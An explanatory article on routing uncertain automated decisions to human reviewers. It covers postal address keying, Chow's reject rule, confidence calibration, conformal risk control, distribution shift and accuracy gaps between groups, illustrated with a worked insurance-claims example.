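# Routing uncertain or high-impact cases from automated systems to human reviewers

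## What does it mean to send some automated decisions to a person?

Deferral, which some writers call "escalation", is the practice of sending a case from an automated system to a human reviewer instead of letting the system decide it alone. Banks do this with payments that look like fraud, and social media companies do it with posts that may break their rules. Software can decide thousands of cases in the time a person needs for one, but it gets some of them wrong. If the errors tend to fall among cases that the software can identify in advance, a fairly small staff can catch many of them.

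### Letters that the machines could not read

The US Postal Service (USPS) has worked this way since 1991. Before that, people read much of the mail. *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003) reports that the letter-sorting machines of the 1960s and 1970s each needed 17 operators to read letters and key in ZIP codes. In 1982, the Postal Service introduced optical readers, which took over much of the printed mail but could not read most handwriting.

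GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the Postal Service handled the billions of letters left over. The sorting plant sent a picture of each envelope over a telephone line to another site, where an operator, or "keyer", read the address on a screen and typed enough of it for the equipment to produce a barcode. Later machines used the barcode to sort the letter.

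*Direct Testimony of Linda A. Kingsley* (2001), given to the commission that reviewed postal prices, describes what happened when a sorting machine failed to read an address. The machine sprayed a fluorescent tag on the back of the letter and sent the image to a second reading program, which used much the same technology but had more time. By 2001 this program could resolve 68% of the images it received, and only the rest went to a keyer, who typed the address. Staff then fed the letter through a sorter again, which read the tag, looked up the answer and printed the barcode. Tanton, who recalls the process from the supplier's side in *Becoming More Clear*, says that in the early years the letter waited in a tray for about half an hour between the two passes.

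One keyer told USPS's staff news that each person handles around 900 images an hour, with about 3.5 seconds to look, type and move on. According to USPS's *Postal Operations* for 2002, the screen often showed the machine's partial reading, so a few keystrokes were enough.

The share of mail that needed a keyer fell sharply over three decades. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of addresses; by 2024 they could read about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Handwriting accounts for much of the change. The machines read under 2% of handwritten addresses in 1997 and about 80% in 2003. The Postal Service had 55 keying centres at the peak, 20 in 2003 and 15 in 2005. Since 2014 it has had one, in Salt Lake City.

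The number of images also fell. The Postal Service has published three figures for the peak: 19 billion a year in *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013), 24 billion in the 2003 paper and about 25 billion in Kingsley's testimony. Salt Lake City received about 2.3 million images a day in 2024, or about 840 million a year, which is less than a twentieth of the lowest peak figure.

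In 1991 the Postal Service expected better reading machines to phase out keying. By 1995, GAO found, it was planning for more keying and had no end date. More than 730 people still worked at the last keying centre when it turned thirty. Keying has lasted partly because 1% of a very large number of letters is still a large number. New kinds of work also kept arriving. USPS's *Postal Operations* for 2005 reports that the number of letter images was falling, but new parcel sorters and a mail-forwarding system had begun sending images to keyers too. The letters that remain are also hard to read. "N's can be R's and H's can be N's," a veteran keyer explained in a 2022 article from NALC, the letter carriers' union.

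### The parts of such a system

A bank's fraud desk and a postal keying centre have the same basic parts. The first is a score that separates the cases the system handles well from those it doesn't. Very often this is a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its decision is to be right.

The system then needs a rule for using the scores to choose which cases go to a person. The simplest rule sends a case to a person when the system's confidence is below a threshold. Chow's rule, from 1957, gives the best threshold when a mistake and a review each have a known cost. A rule can also account for the stakes, for example by sending a very large payment to a person however confident the system is.

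The selected cases form a queue, because the rate at which they arrive doesn't match the pace at which reviewers work. The queue has to be staffed, and GAO's auditors calculated that 23 billion images a year would require at least 17,000 operators, each reviewing 750 an hour. Each reviewer has a given amount of time, the information on the screen and their own level of skill at the task.

Sending a case to a person means deciding what happens to it while it waits. A letter can sit in a tray for half an hour without bothering anyone, but a payment on hold may leave someone unable to pay rent. A post that may break the rules can either stay up, where people will keep reading it, or come down, which silences the author even if they did nothing wrong. The system's designer therefore has to choose a default, which serves as the decision until a reviewer reaches the case.

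### Where the person stands

In mail sorting, people see only the cases that the system selects. If the machine mistakes the return address for the destination and doesn't send the image to a keyer, the letter goes back to its sender before anyone can correct the mistake. This is a confident error, a wrong decision with a confidence score high enough to escape review.

Other systems have a person review every case and use software only to change the order. In radiology, for example, triage devices move scans with a suspected urgent finding up the radiologist's reading list. If the software misses a bleed in the brain, a radiologist will still read the scan, but the patient will wait longer, and the delay may harm them.

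Software can also decide which cases get a second reader. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a randomised trial in which software estimated the risk in each examination and sent those at low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those at high risk to two. If the software rates a high-risk examination too low, one radiologist reads it instead of two. The paper also describes a variant, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every examination and the software could refer an examination to their consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it.

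A good result in one of these arrangements is weak evidence that another will work. For example, software that safely removes the second of two human readers might do badly if it removed the only one.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer uses software to decide 10,000 claims a day, and the software gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the insurer also knows which decisions were wrong, although real organisations seldom know this in full because they rarely recheck decisions that nobody questioned. The claims fall into three bands.

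| Confidence score | Claims a day | Decided wrongly | Error rate in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Below 0.90 | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

If the insurer sends the lowest band to human reviewers, its deferral rate, the share of all cases that goes to reviewers, is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Its coverage, the share that the system decides itself, is the other 95%. If the reviewers are always right, they catch 170 of the 300 errors, or 57%. If the insurer picked 500 claims at random instead of by score, the reviewers would catch 15 errors on average.

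That leaves 130 errors among the 9,500 claims that no one reviews, an error rate of about 1.4%. Researchers call the error rate among cases the system decides itself the selective risk. The system decides a case itself when its confidence score c is at least the threshold t, here 0.90. Coverage is the probability that c ≥ t, and selective risk is the average loss over those cases. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct decision as 0, the average loss equals the error rate. An insurer could give more weight to a wrongly refused operation than to a wrongly paid windscreen claim, and the definition would still hold.

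Neither number means much alone. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which proposes tests for software that reads financial documents, says that anyone who reports accuracy on the accepted cases must also report coverage. For example, the insurer could cut its selective risk to 0.5% by raising the threshold to 0.99, but reviewers would then face 2,000 claims a day instead of 500. The paper also asks for the reviewers' workload, the time from start to finish, and the rate of serious errors among accepted cases, which an overall error rate can hide.

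Coverage can also make a system look better than it is. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy, along with two checking modules that choose which outlines a person should review. In 1,167 of 3,968 archived records, the software had drawn nothing, although the organ was there. Both modules passed all of these blanks because the measure in use did not count a blank as a bad outline. The blanks made up about 76% of everything each module passed. The paper does not present this as a failure rate in ordinary clinical use, but it is a good reason to check what a system has covered before being impressed by how much it covers.

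By 2003, Postal Service engineers had set a dollar value on each improvement in the read rate, a form of coverage, and on each reduction in errors, and they paid suppliers accordingly. If they had paid for the read rate alone, a supplier could have earned a bonus by having the machine guess.

This all depends on the confidence scores, and one way they can fail is by being poorly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that 90% of decisions given 90% confidence are right. The insurer's scores pass a rough check, since the software is right 94% of the time in the middle band, where scores run from 0.90 to 0.99. If it were right only 80% of the time there, the scores would be too high, and a threshold of 0.90 would let through far more errors than expected. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that even a carefully chosen threshold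 can work poorly when the scores are badly calibrated.

Scores that were once reliable can also become unreliable because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those its makers built and tested it on. Suppose a hailstorm brings the insurer thousands of claims for a kind of roof damage that is rare in its old records. The software may give nearly all of them low scores and send reviewers more claims than they can handle, or it may give high scores to decisions it has no good basis for. Rabanser describes both outcomes, and the second is harder to notice because the queue looks normal.

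The figure of 170 errors caught assumes that reviewers never make a mistake. A tired reviewer may approve a wrong decision, or overturn one of the 330 correct decisions in the lowest band. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, therefore evaluates human review as part of the system, counting the reliability and cost of the reviewers as well as the software. Later sections test the assumption of perfect reviewers and the example's unstated assumptions, such as that the staff can review 500 claims a day.

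## How does a confidence threshold pick the cases?

The standard rule for setting a threshold comes from work on machines that read cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working out how a machine should read deteriorated numerals in magnetic ink. Chow published an answer in 1957 in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* and returned to it in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

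### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

Chow's machine can classify a mark as a 0, a 1 and so on, or it can reject the mark. A rejected mark is scanned again or goes to a person. The machine computes the expected loss of each option and chooses the option with the lowest.

Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and a review costs R. If p is the probability that the system's decision is wrong, letting the decision stand costs pE on average. The system should therefore defer when pE is greater than R, which is the same as deferring when p is greater than R/E. Confidence is 1 − p, so the confidence threshold is 1 − R/E. (If a correct decision also has a cost, C, the cut-off for p becomes (R − C)/(E − C).)

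Suppose a review costs the insurer 5 and a wrong decision costs 100, in any unit, since the rule uses only the ratio. The cut-off is then an error probability of 5%. The error rate is 34% in the lowest band of claims, 6% in the middle band and 0.5% in the top band, so the insurer should send the lowest two bands to reviewers and let the software decide the top one. If a wrong decision costs only 50, the cut-off rises to 10% and only the lowest band is worth reviewing. The daily totals, which assume that reviewers are always right, confirm this.

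| Claims that people review | Daily cost if an error costs 100 | Daily cost if an error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Lowest band (500) | 15,500 | 9,000 |
| Lower two bands (2,000) | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All (10,000) | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Reviewing the middle band costs 7,500 and prevents 90 errors, which saves 9,000 at the higher error cost and 4,500 at the lower one. Reviewing the top band as well would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than 1,000.

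Treating each band as a block is a simplification. An error probability of 5% corresponds to a confidence of 0.95, which falls inside the middle band. If the scores are accurate within that band, the insurer would do better to split it at 0.95 and have the software handle the claims above that point.

The rule also implies that some systems should never defer. If the only choices are to pay a claim or refuse it, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so p is at most 50%. An insurer whose reviews cost more than half as much as its errors should therefore let the software decide every claim.

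Chow allowed each kind of mistake its own penalty, since reading a 4 as a 9 may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk. The penalty for sending a case to review, R, is harder to set. It is higher for kinds of claims that the reviewer often gets wrong, and a single fixed R doesn't account for this.

### The risk–coverage curve

Many organisations can't quantify the harm an error would do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, and ask what penalty anyone would assign to the handover. They prefer to let the user choose a threshold from a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk (vertical axis) against coverage (horizontal axis) across thresholds.

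At the right-hand edge of the insurer's curve, the software decides every case and gets 3% of them wrong. Further left, selective risk falls to 1.37% at 95% coverage and 0.5% at 80%. Sending the first 5% of cases to reviewers therefore lowers the risk by 1.63 percentage points, while sending the next 15% lowers it by only another 0.87.

A system's curve can be judged against two hypothetical ones. If the insurer picked claims for review at random, the curve would be flat at 3%. If the scores were perfect, the 300 wrong decisions would have the 300 lowest scores, and the curve would reach zero at 97% coverage. Rabanser measures the gap between a system's curve and the perfect one and breaks it down into five sources of error.

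Chow's 1970 paper uses a different curve, which plots errors as a share of all cases against the deferral rate. At any point its slope equals minus the cut-off for p, because the cut-off is the chance that the next claim in line for review is wrong. With a cut-off of 5%, reviewing the next 100 claims removes about five errors. As the insurer defers more claims, each additional review removes fewer errors on average. Reviewers find an error in about one of every 3 claims in the lowest band, one of every 17 in the middle band and one of every 200 in the top band.

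### When the order of the scores is enough

Suppose the insurer has staff for 500 reviews a day. It can sort the claims by score and send the lowest 500 to reviewers. This uses only the ranking, so the insurer doesn't need to know what a score of 0.90 means. Chow proved that if the scores rank the claims correctly, no other way of deferring the same share leaves fewer errors.

A cost-based cut-off treats scores as probabilities, so they need to be well calibrated as well as correctly ranked. Suppose a new version of the insurer's software reports the square root of each old score, so that 0.81 becomes 0.90 and 0.90 becomes about 0.95. The claims stay in the same order, with the same 500 last, but the scores are now badly calibrated. An insurer that defers everything below 0.95 will let nearly the whole middle band through, because those claims now score above the cut-off. At an error cost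 of 100, that wastes about 1,500 a day.

Calibrated scores can also be useless for choosing which claims to review. The software is right 97% of the time, so if it gave every claim a confidence of 0.97, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish one claim from another. This is an extreme case of Rabanser's point that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking.

If the scores are calibrated, an organisation can estimate its error rate without checking any decisions. It adds up 1 − confidence over the cases the system keeps to get the expected number of errors. Chow suggested testing the model behind the scores by comparing this estimate with the errors people find. In a 1972 paper in Agrawala's collection, Fukunaga and Kessell found that such estimates are too low when the model learns its probabilities from a limited sample. This overconfidence makes a cost-based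 rule send too few cases to reviewers.

The accuracy of confidence scores can also vary from one kind of case to another. If the software's scores are too high for theft claims but accurate for windscreen claims, the insurer would do better with a separate threshold for each.

### Where confidence scores come from

A neural network that sorts cases into categories usually ends with a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores into one positive number per category, with all the numbers adding up to 1. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these numbers. It isn't guaranteed to behave like a probability, even though it looks like one. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this needn't matter when the score is only used to rank cases.

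Another approach is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model started from different random points, and see how much the copies disagree. Training many large models takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, each time with a random part switched off, and measures how much its answer varies. Rabanser instead compares versions of one model saved at different stages of its training.

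A simple confidence score can work as well as or better than a more elaborate one. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the largest softmax value with Monte Carlo dropout on three collections of photographs. The risk–coverage curves were almost identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, softmax did much better. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

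Language models need other methods, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability of one wording is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten refuse a claim, the score is 0.8. This takes several times as much computation, and a model that misreads a policy the same way every time will still score 1.0.

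The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates this number the way it generates any other text, so the insurer has to check the numbers against real outcomes before relying on them. The numbers can also cluster at a few round values. If the model gives 3,000 claims a confidence of 95%, no threshold can pick out 500 of them. Chow's 1970 paper covers such ties, and the solution is to choose among the tied cases at random.

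### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to repair calibration without retraining the model. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores, the probability of category i becomes

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and lowers the model's confidence, while one below 1 does the reverse. If the raw score for paying a claim is 4 points above the score for refusing it, the confidence is 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 2. An engineer chooses the temperature by trying values on held-out cases, which have known answers and weren't used to train the model, and keeping the value that gives the true answers the highest probability overall.

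Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's decisions, because the category with the highest raw score stays highest at any temperature. With only two categories, it doesn't change the ranking of cases either. An insurer that always reviews the 500 lowest-confidence claims would therefore gain nothing from it, but one that uses a cost-based cut-off could gain a lot.

With more than two categories, changing the temperature T can change which cases rank as most confident. Suppose the leading category in one case has a single serious rival 2 points behind, and in another case has nine rivals, each 5 points behind. At T = 1, the second case has the higher confidence, 0.94 against 0.88. At T = 2, the nine rivals together count for more, and the second case falls to 0.58 while the first falls to 0.73. The new ranking may be better or worse, since the engineer chose T to correct the probabilities.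 A single T also can't correct a model that is overconfident about theft and underconfident about windscreens.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

One way to set a threshold is to try several on held-out cases and keep the one with the best coverage at an acceptable error rate. But a threshold may look good because few errors happened to fall above it in that sample, and someone who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks good by chance.

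Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by requiring a safety margin. The user supplies their procedure with a trained model, its confidence scores, a sample of m held-out cases, a target for selective risk and a small probability δ of missing that target.

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence, and set a trial threshold at the score of the case in the middle.
2. Count the cases at or above the threshold and the errors among them.
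3. Work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. This upper bound is the rate at which so few errors would turn up with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which lets the system keep more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Halve the range that remains and repeat, k times in all, where k is the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up. Report the last threshold and its bound.

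Dividing δ by k pays for the luck, because each trial threshold gets only a share of the total allowance for being wrong.

Suppose the insurer tests a threshold of 0.90 on 1,000 held-out claims, with δ at 0.001. The software keeps 950 and gets 13 wrong, an error rate of 1.4%, and the bound is about 3.4%. With 10,000 held-out claims and 130 errors among the 9,500 that the software keeps, the observed rate is the same but the bound drops to about 1.9%. An insurer with a target of 2% could use this threshold only with the larger sample.

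Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ at 0.001, and in every run they reported, the error rate on fresh test images stayed below the bound. Coverage, the share of images the system kept, varied by dataset. With a target error rate of 2%, it was 85% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, 21% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and 26% on ImageNet with the better of two networks. A weak model can meet a strict target by deciding very few cases itself. If the scores rank cases badly enough, the procedure may miss the target, and the bound it reports will then be above the target.

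With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample will produce a threshold whose true selective risk is no higher than the bound. This guarantee applies to the average over all the cases the system keeps, not to any single case or group of cases, so the insurer could meet its 2% target overall while getting 10% of flood claims wrong.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes another method, which suits losses that never increase as the threshold rises. One example is the share of all claims that the software decides wrongly. Raising the threshold only takes decisions away from the software, so it can't add to these errors.

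The user picks a limit α and scores the loss on each of n held-out cases between 0 and 1. The method then chooses the lowest threshold at which

(total loss on the held-out cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next case wrong and no one reviews it. In the sample of 1,000 claims, a threshold of 0.90 gives (13 + 1)/1,001, or just under 1.4%. If the insurer will accept 1.5% of all claims being wrong and unreviewed, 0.90 is high enough.

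If the new claim is of the same kind as the n held-out claims, it is equally likely to have been any of the n + 1. The formula keeps the average loss over all n + 1 within the limit, even if the new claim has the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the new claim is therefore within the limit.

This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in one respect: it averages over both the new case and the held-out sample (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An insurer with an unlucky sample may set its threshold too low and keep using it for a year. Other insurers' samples may make their thresholds too strict, which balances the average but doesn't help this insurer.

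Selective risk doesn't meet the method's condition, because it can rise with the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold sends another 1,000 claims from the top band to reviewers, and the software was right about all of them. The band's 40 errors are now among 7,000 automated claims instead of 8,000, so selective risk rises from 0.5% to 0.57%. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly on losses of this kind.

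Angelopoulos's proposed repair depends on stability, meaning how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the held-out sample. The user estimates this change and tightens the limit by that amount. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. An older method with a guarantee closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's exceeded the target by more and kept fewer images.

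The correction was small because the scores ranked the images well. If the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds, one extra case can move the chosen threshold a long way. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the held-out data, but has not yet proved that the estimate is always large enough. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a general bound on how far the risk can exceed the limit for losses that may rise and fall. The excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of held-out cases, so halving it takes about four times as many.

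All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, as if the two sets had been shuffled together. A hailstorm makes that assumption false immediately, and a new policy or a new kind of fraud can too. So can the way the insurer gathers the held-out sample. If it knows the right answer only for claims that customers appealed or staff reviewed, those claims are probably harder than the rest, and the guarantees for a threshold set on them don't cover ordinary claims.

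### When deferring more cases doesn't help

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows when raising the threshold is guaranteed not to make the remaining decisions less accurate. The cases in every band of scores must be no more accurate, on average, than all the cases above that band. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone. The proof follows from how averages work. Raising the threshold removes a band of cases, and the accuracy before removal is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy above it. If the band is more accurate than the cases above it, removing it lowers the average.

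The insurer's bands pass this check because accuracy rises with confidence. The software is correct on about 66% of claims in the lowest band, about 94% in the middle band and 99.5% in the top band. It is correct on 98.6% of claims in the upper two bands combined. Any organisation with held-out data can run the same check before it turns on a threshold, although wide bands may hide ranges where accuracy falls as confidence rises.

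The theorem shows little more than that the confidence score must measure what it is supposed to measure, as Doku admits. The experiments are more informative. One used MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings, and a model that predicted how many stars a viewer would give a film, with the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score. Doku held back the least confident predictions and measured the typical size of the error in the rest.

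In one test the viewers were new to the model, so the score counted only the film's earlier ratings. The typical error fell steadily from 1.057 stars with nothing held back to 1.012 with a quarter held back. In another test the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones, and the score was the smaller of the viewer's and the film's rating counts. The error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with the first 10% held back, then rose to 1.035 with a quarter held back. The likely reason is that a long history helps the model while tastes stay the same, but once they change, the viewers with the longest histories may be the ones it gets wrong.

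Doku then tried to repair the threshold by using the most recent ratings to re-estimate how accurate each level of confidence was. This didn't help. With 15% held back, the average error was 1.032 stars, compared with 1.028 without the repair. Nearly all the difference came from the first block of ratings, which had no recent ratings to learn from. In the other three blocks, the two methods performed almost equally. One would expect this result if the problem was the ranking rather than the calibration.

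Doku did lower the error by training five copies of the model and holding back the predictions on which they disagreed most. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, with one small rise along the way. A score based only on how recent the ratings were also beat the simple count, but adding the counts back in made that score worse.

These differences are small, less than 1% of the error in the case that went wrong, and Doku notes that the evidence for this kind of failure comes mainly from one dataset. An inversion can also have a more ordinary cause, such as poorly chosen weights in the confidence score. In data from the advertising company Criteo, a score with hand-picked weights put customers with a 9.3% chance of buying in the low-confidence group and customers with a 6.9% chance in the middle one. When Doku fitted the weights to the data instead, the groups were in the right order.

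A system can pass this check and still decide too few cases to be useful. Doku also tested software that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of twelve care pathways. Accuracy rose with every increase in the threshold, from 35% with no threshold to 93% at 0.8. At that threshold, the software decided only 3% of the stays, and people would have had to assign the rest.

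## Why do some wrong decisions never reach a reviewer?

Suppose the insurer begins to cover electric bikes and gets 300 claims a day for them, on top of its usual 10,000. Its software was trained on claims for ordinary bicycles. It gives every electric bike claim a confidence score above 0.99 but decides 20% of them wrongly, because it doesn't apply a separate limit on battery payments.

| | Before | After |
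|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| Claims sent to reviewers | 500 | 500 |
| Claims the software decides itself | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Errors that no one reviews | 130 | 190 |
| Selective risk | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The reviewers have no reason to notice, because they still get 500 claims a day and find 170 errors. The deferral rate falls slightly, from 5% to 4.9%, while the number of undetected errors rises by nearly half. An insurer that estimates its errors from the scores, by adding up 1 − confidence, would expect fewer than 3 errors among the 300 new claims, but there are 60. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send reviewers another 1,500 claims a day, but none of the electric bike claims.

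### Cases unlike the training data

The electric bikes are a case of distribution shift. Confidence scores can fail badly under such a shift, as tests on satellite images show. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which a simpler program can then classify. Some of the encoders had trained on satellite and aerial images, and others mostly on everyday photographs. The team used clean images to train a small classifier on each encoder's features, then tested it on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

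Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the heaviest. Confidence fell much less. On clean images, the decisions left after setting aside the least confident 10% were more accurate than the full set. As the damage to the images grew, this benefit shrank to nothing, and for a few encoders the remaining decisions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

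The team then counted the images that the classifier got wrong with confidence above 0.9 and whose features had moved unusually far from those of the clean version. Across the 15 encoders in this part of the study, 9.9% of test images met these conditions. The count excludes confident errors on images whose features moved less, so the total share of confident errors could be higher.

Encoders trained on satellite images had more confident errors than the others, about 14% against 6%, although the two groups did equally well on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when an image gets worse, so the classifier's confidence doesn't drop. The evidence is a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest confident errors. The encoders also differed in size and design.

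The damage to the images was artificial and the team didn't retrain the encoders for each task, so 9.9% isn't an estimate for any working system. The more useful result for a buyer may be that the encoders with the best calibration on clean images were hardly more likely than the others to be the best calibrated under cloud.

Distribution shift can also fill the review queue. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took English posts that people had labelled hateful or harmless and generated versions that mix Tamil and English. Their system gave each post a hate score, allowed posts below 0.031, flagged posts above 0.80 and sent the rest to a reviewer. They had chosen both thresholds using English posts.

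| Result for 3,017 posts | English | Tamil–English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged automatically | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed automatically | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The system treated 26.5% of the posts differently in their English and mixed-language versions. A platform that tracked only missed hate would think the system worked better on mixed-language posts. Its review queue would show the extra reviews, but not the harmless posts that no longer reached a reviewer. The system automatically flagged the mixed versions of 28% of the harmless posts it had sent to a reviewer in English. It also flagged a mixed version of "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", which it had allowed in English.

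The team discarded about a quarter of the generated posts as faulty, and real posts that mix two languages may give different results. The results also depend heavily on the model. A second hate detector flagged 2.9% of harmless posts in English but 43.6% in the mixed-language version, while its review rate hardly changed.

### Language models that are confident and wrong

A language model's confidence scores can be well calibrated for one set of questions and badly calibrated for another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The model answered a factual question and then assessed whether its answer was true. The team turned the probability it gave to "True" into a confidence score. They calibrated the scores on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and applied the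 same calibration to NQ-Open, whose questions come from people's Google searches.

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.65 should keep the error rate below 35%. On new TriviaQA questions, 23.0% of the answers above the threshold were wrong. On NQ-Open, the automatic grader marked 67 of 106 such answers (63.2%) wrong, though some were probably right, because it rejected any answer that didn't match its list. When a person checked 75 responses to NQ-Open questions, 19 that the grader had marked wrong were correct.

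The scores also ranked answers less well on NQ-Open, where a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 78% on TriviaQA. Recalibrating the scores would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. The team also trained a separate version of the model to judge the answers, which cut the error rate at the same threshold to 16.2% on TriviaQA and 45.7% on NQ-Open. Under the team's scoring, which penalises errors, the NQ-Open result was still slightly worse than answering nothing, though after the corrections to the grades the difference was too small to be sure of.

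A model's confidence can also stay high when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video in one test and 6 in the other. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has.

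The practical harm was smaller than this suggests. At the same threshold, the error rate was about 9% with either the full set of frames or 6 frames, while coverage fell from 64% to 54%. The system deferred more questions because enough scores had dropped, even though the median hadn't moved.

The way organisations compare models can also favour confident errors. Most tests count a wrong answer the same way whatever the model's confidence, so expressing low confidence doesn't improve its score. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a measure that counts an appropriate deferral as correct and only a confident wrong answer as a failure. It uses 2,729 studies from five collections to compare six leading models on evidence screening, which means deciding which studies belong in a systematic review.

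The usual ranking of models for this task gives the most weight to recall, the share of relevant studies that a model finds. The top model on that ranking was among the weakest once confident errors counted. It found many relevant studies by confidently including too many studies overall, and it almost never deferred. The best-calibrated model came first on the new measure, whatever the confidence threshold. Buyers would need to see the deferral rate next to such a score, as with selective risk.

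### Misleading cues and small groups

Confident errors also occur on cases that look ordinary. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show fluid also show a tube. A model trained on such X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It will then tend to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this problem and four similar ones in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using photographs, X-rays and text. They grouped the cases in each dataset by the right answer and by whether the misleading cue was present. As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest rose less or fell.

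On MultiNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they tend to rely on words such as "not". When the model deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, models identify hair colour, and the misleading cue is gender. There, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model deferred more cases.

Jones and colleagues explain these missed errors by giving each decision a margin, which equals the confidence if the decision is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at 0 for a probability of 50% and reaches 1 at about 88%. With a threshold of t, the system sends a reviewer every case with a margin between −t and t. Confident errors have margins below −t, so they are not reviewed, and neither are confident correct decisions, which have margins above t.

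Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ only in where the curve is centred.

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy with no deferral | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

Accuracy rises in the first two groups, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 28. It falls in the third group because most of that group's decisions are wrong, so the threshold removes a larger share of its correct decisions than of its errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, accuracy rises with the threshold in any group that starts above 50% and falls in any group that starts below it.

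This suggests narrowing the accuracy gap between groups before applying a threshold. Jones and colleagues tried a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Accuracy became much more similar across the groups, and applying a threshold then helped every group. The method needs training data that records each case's group, which an organisation may not have.

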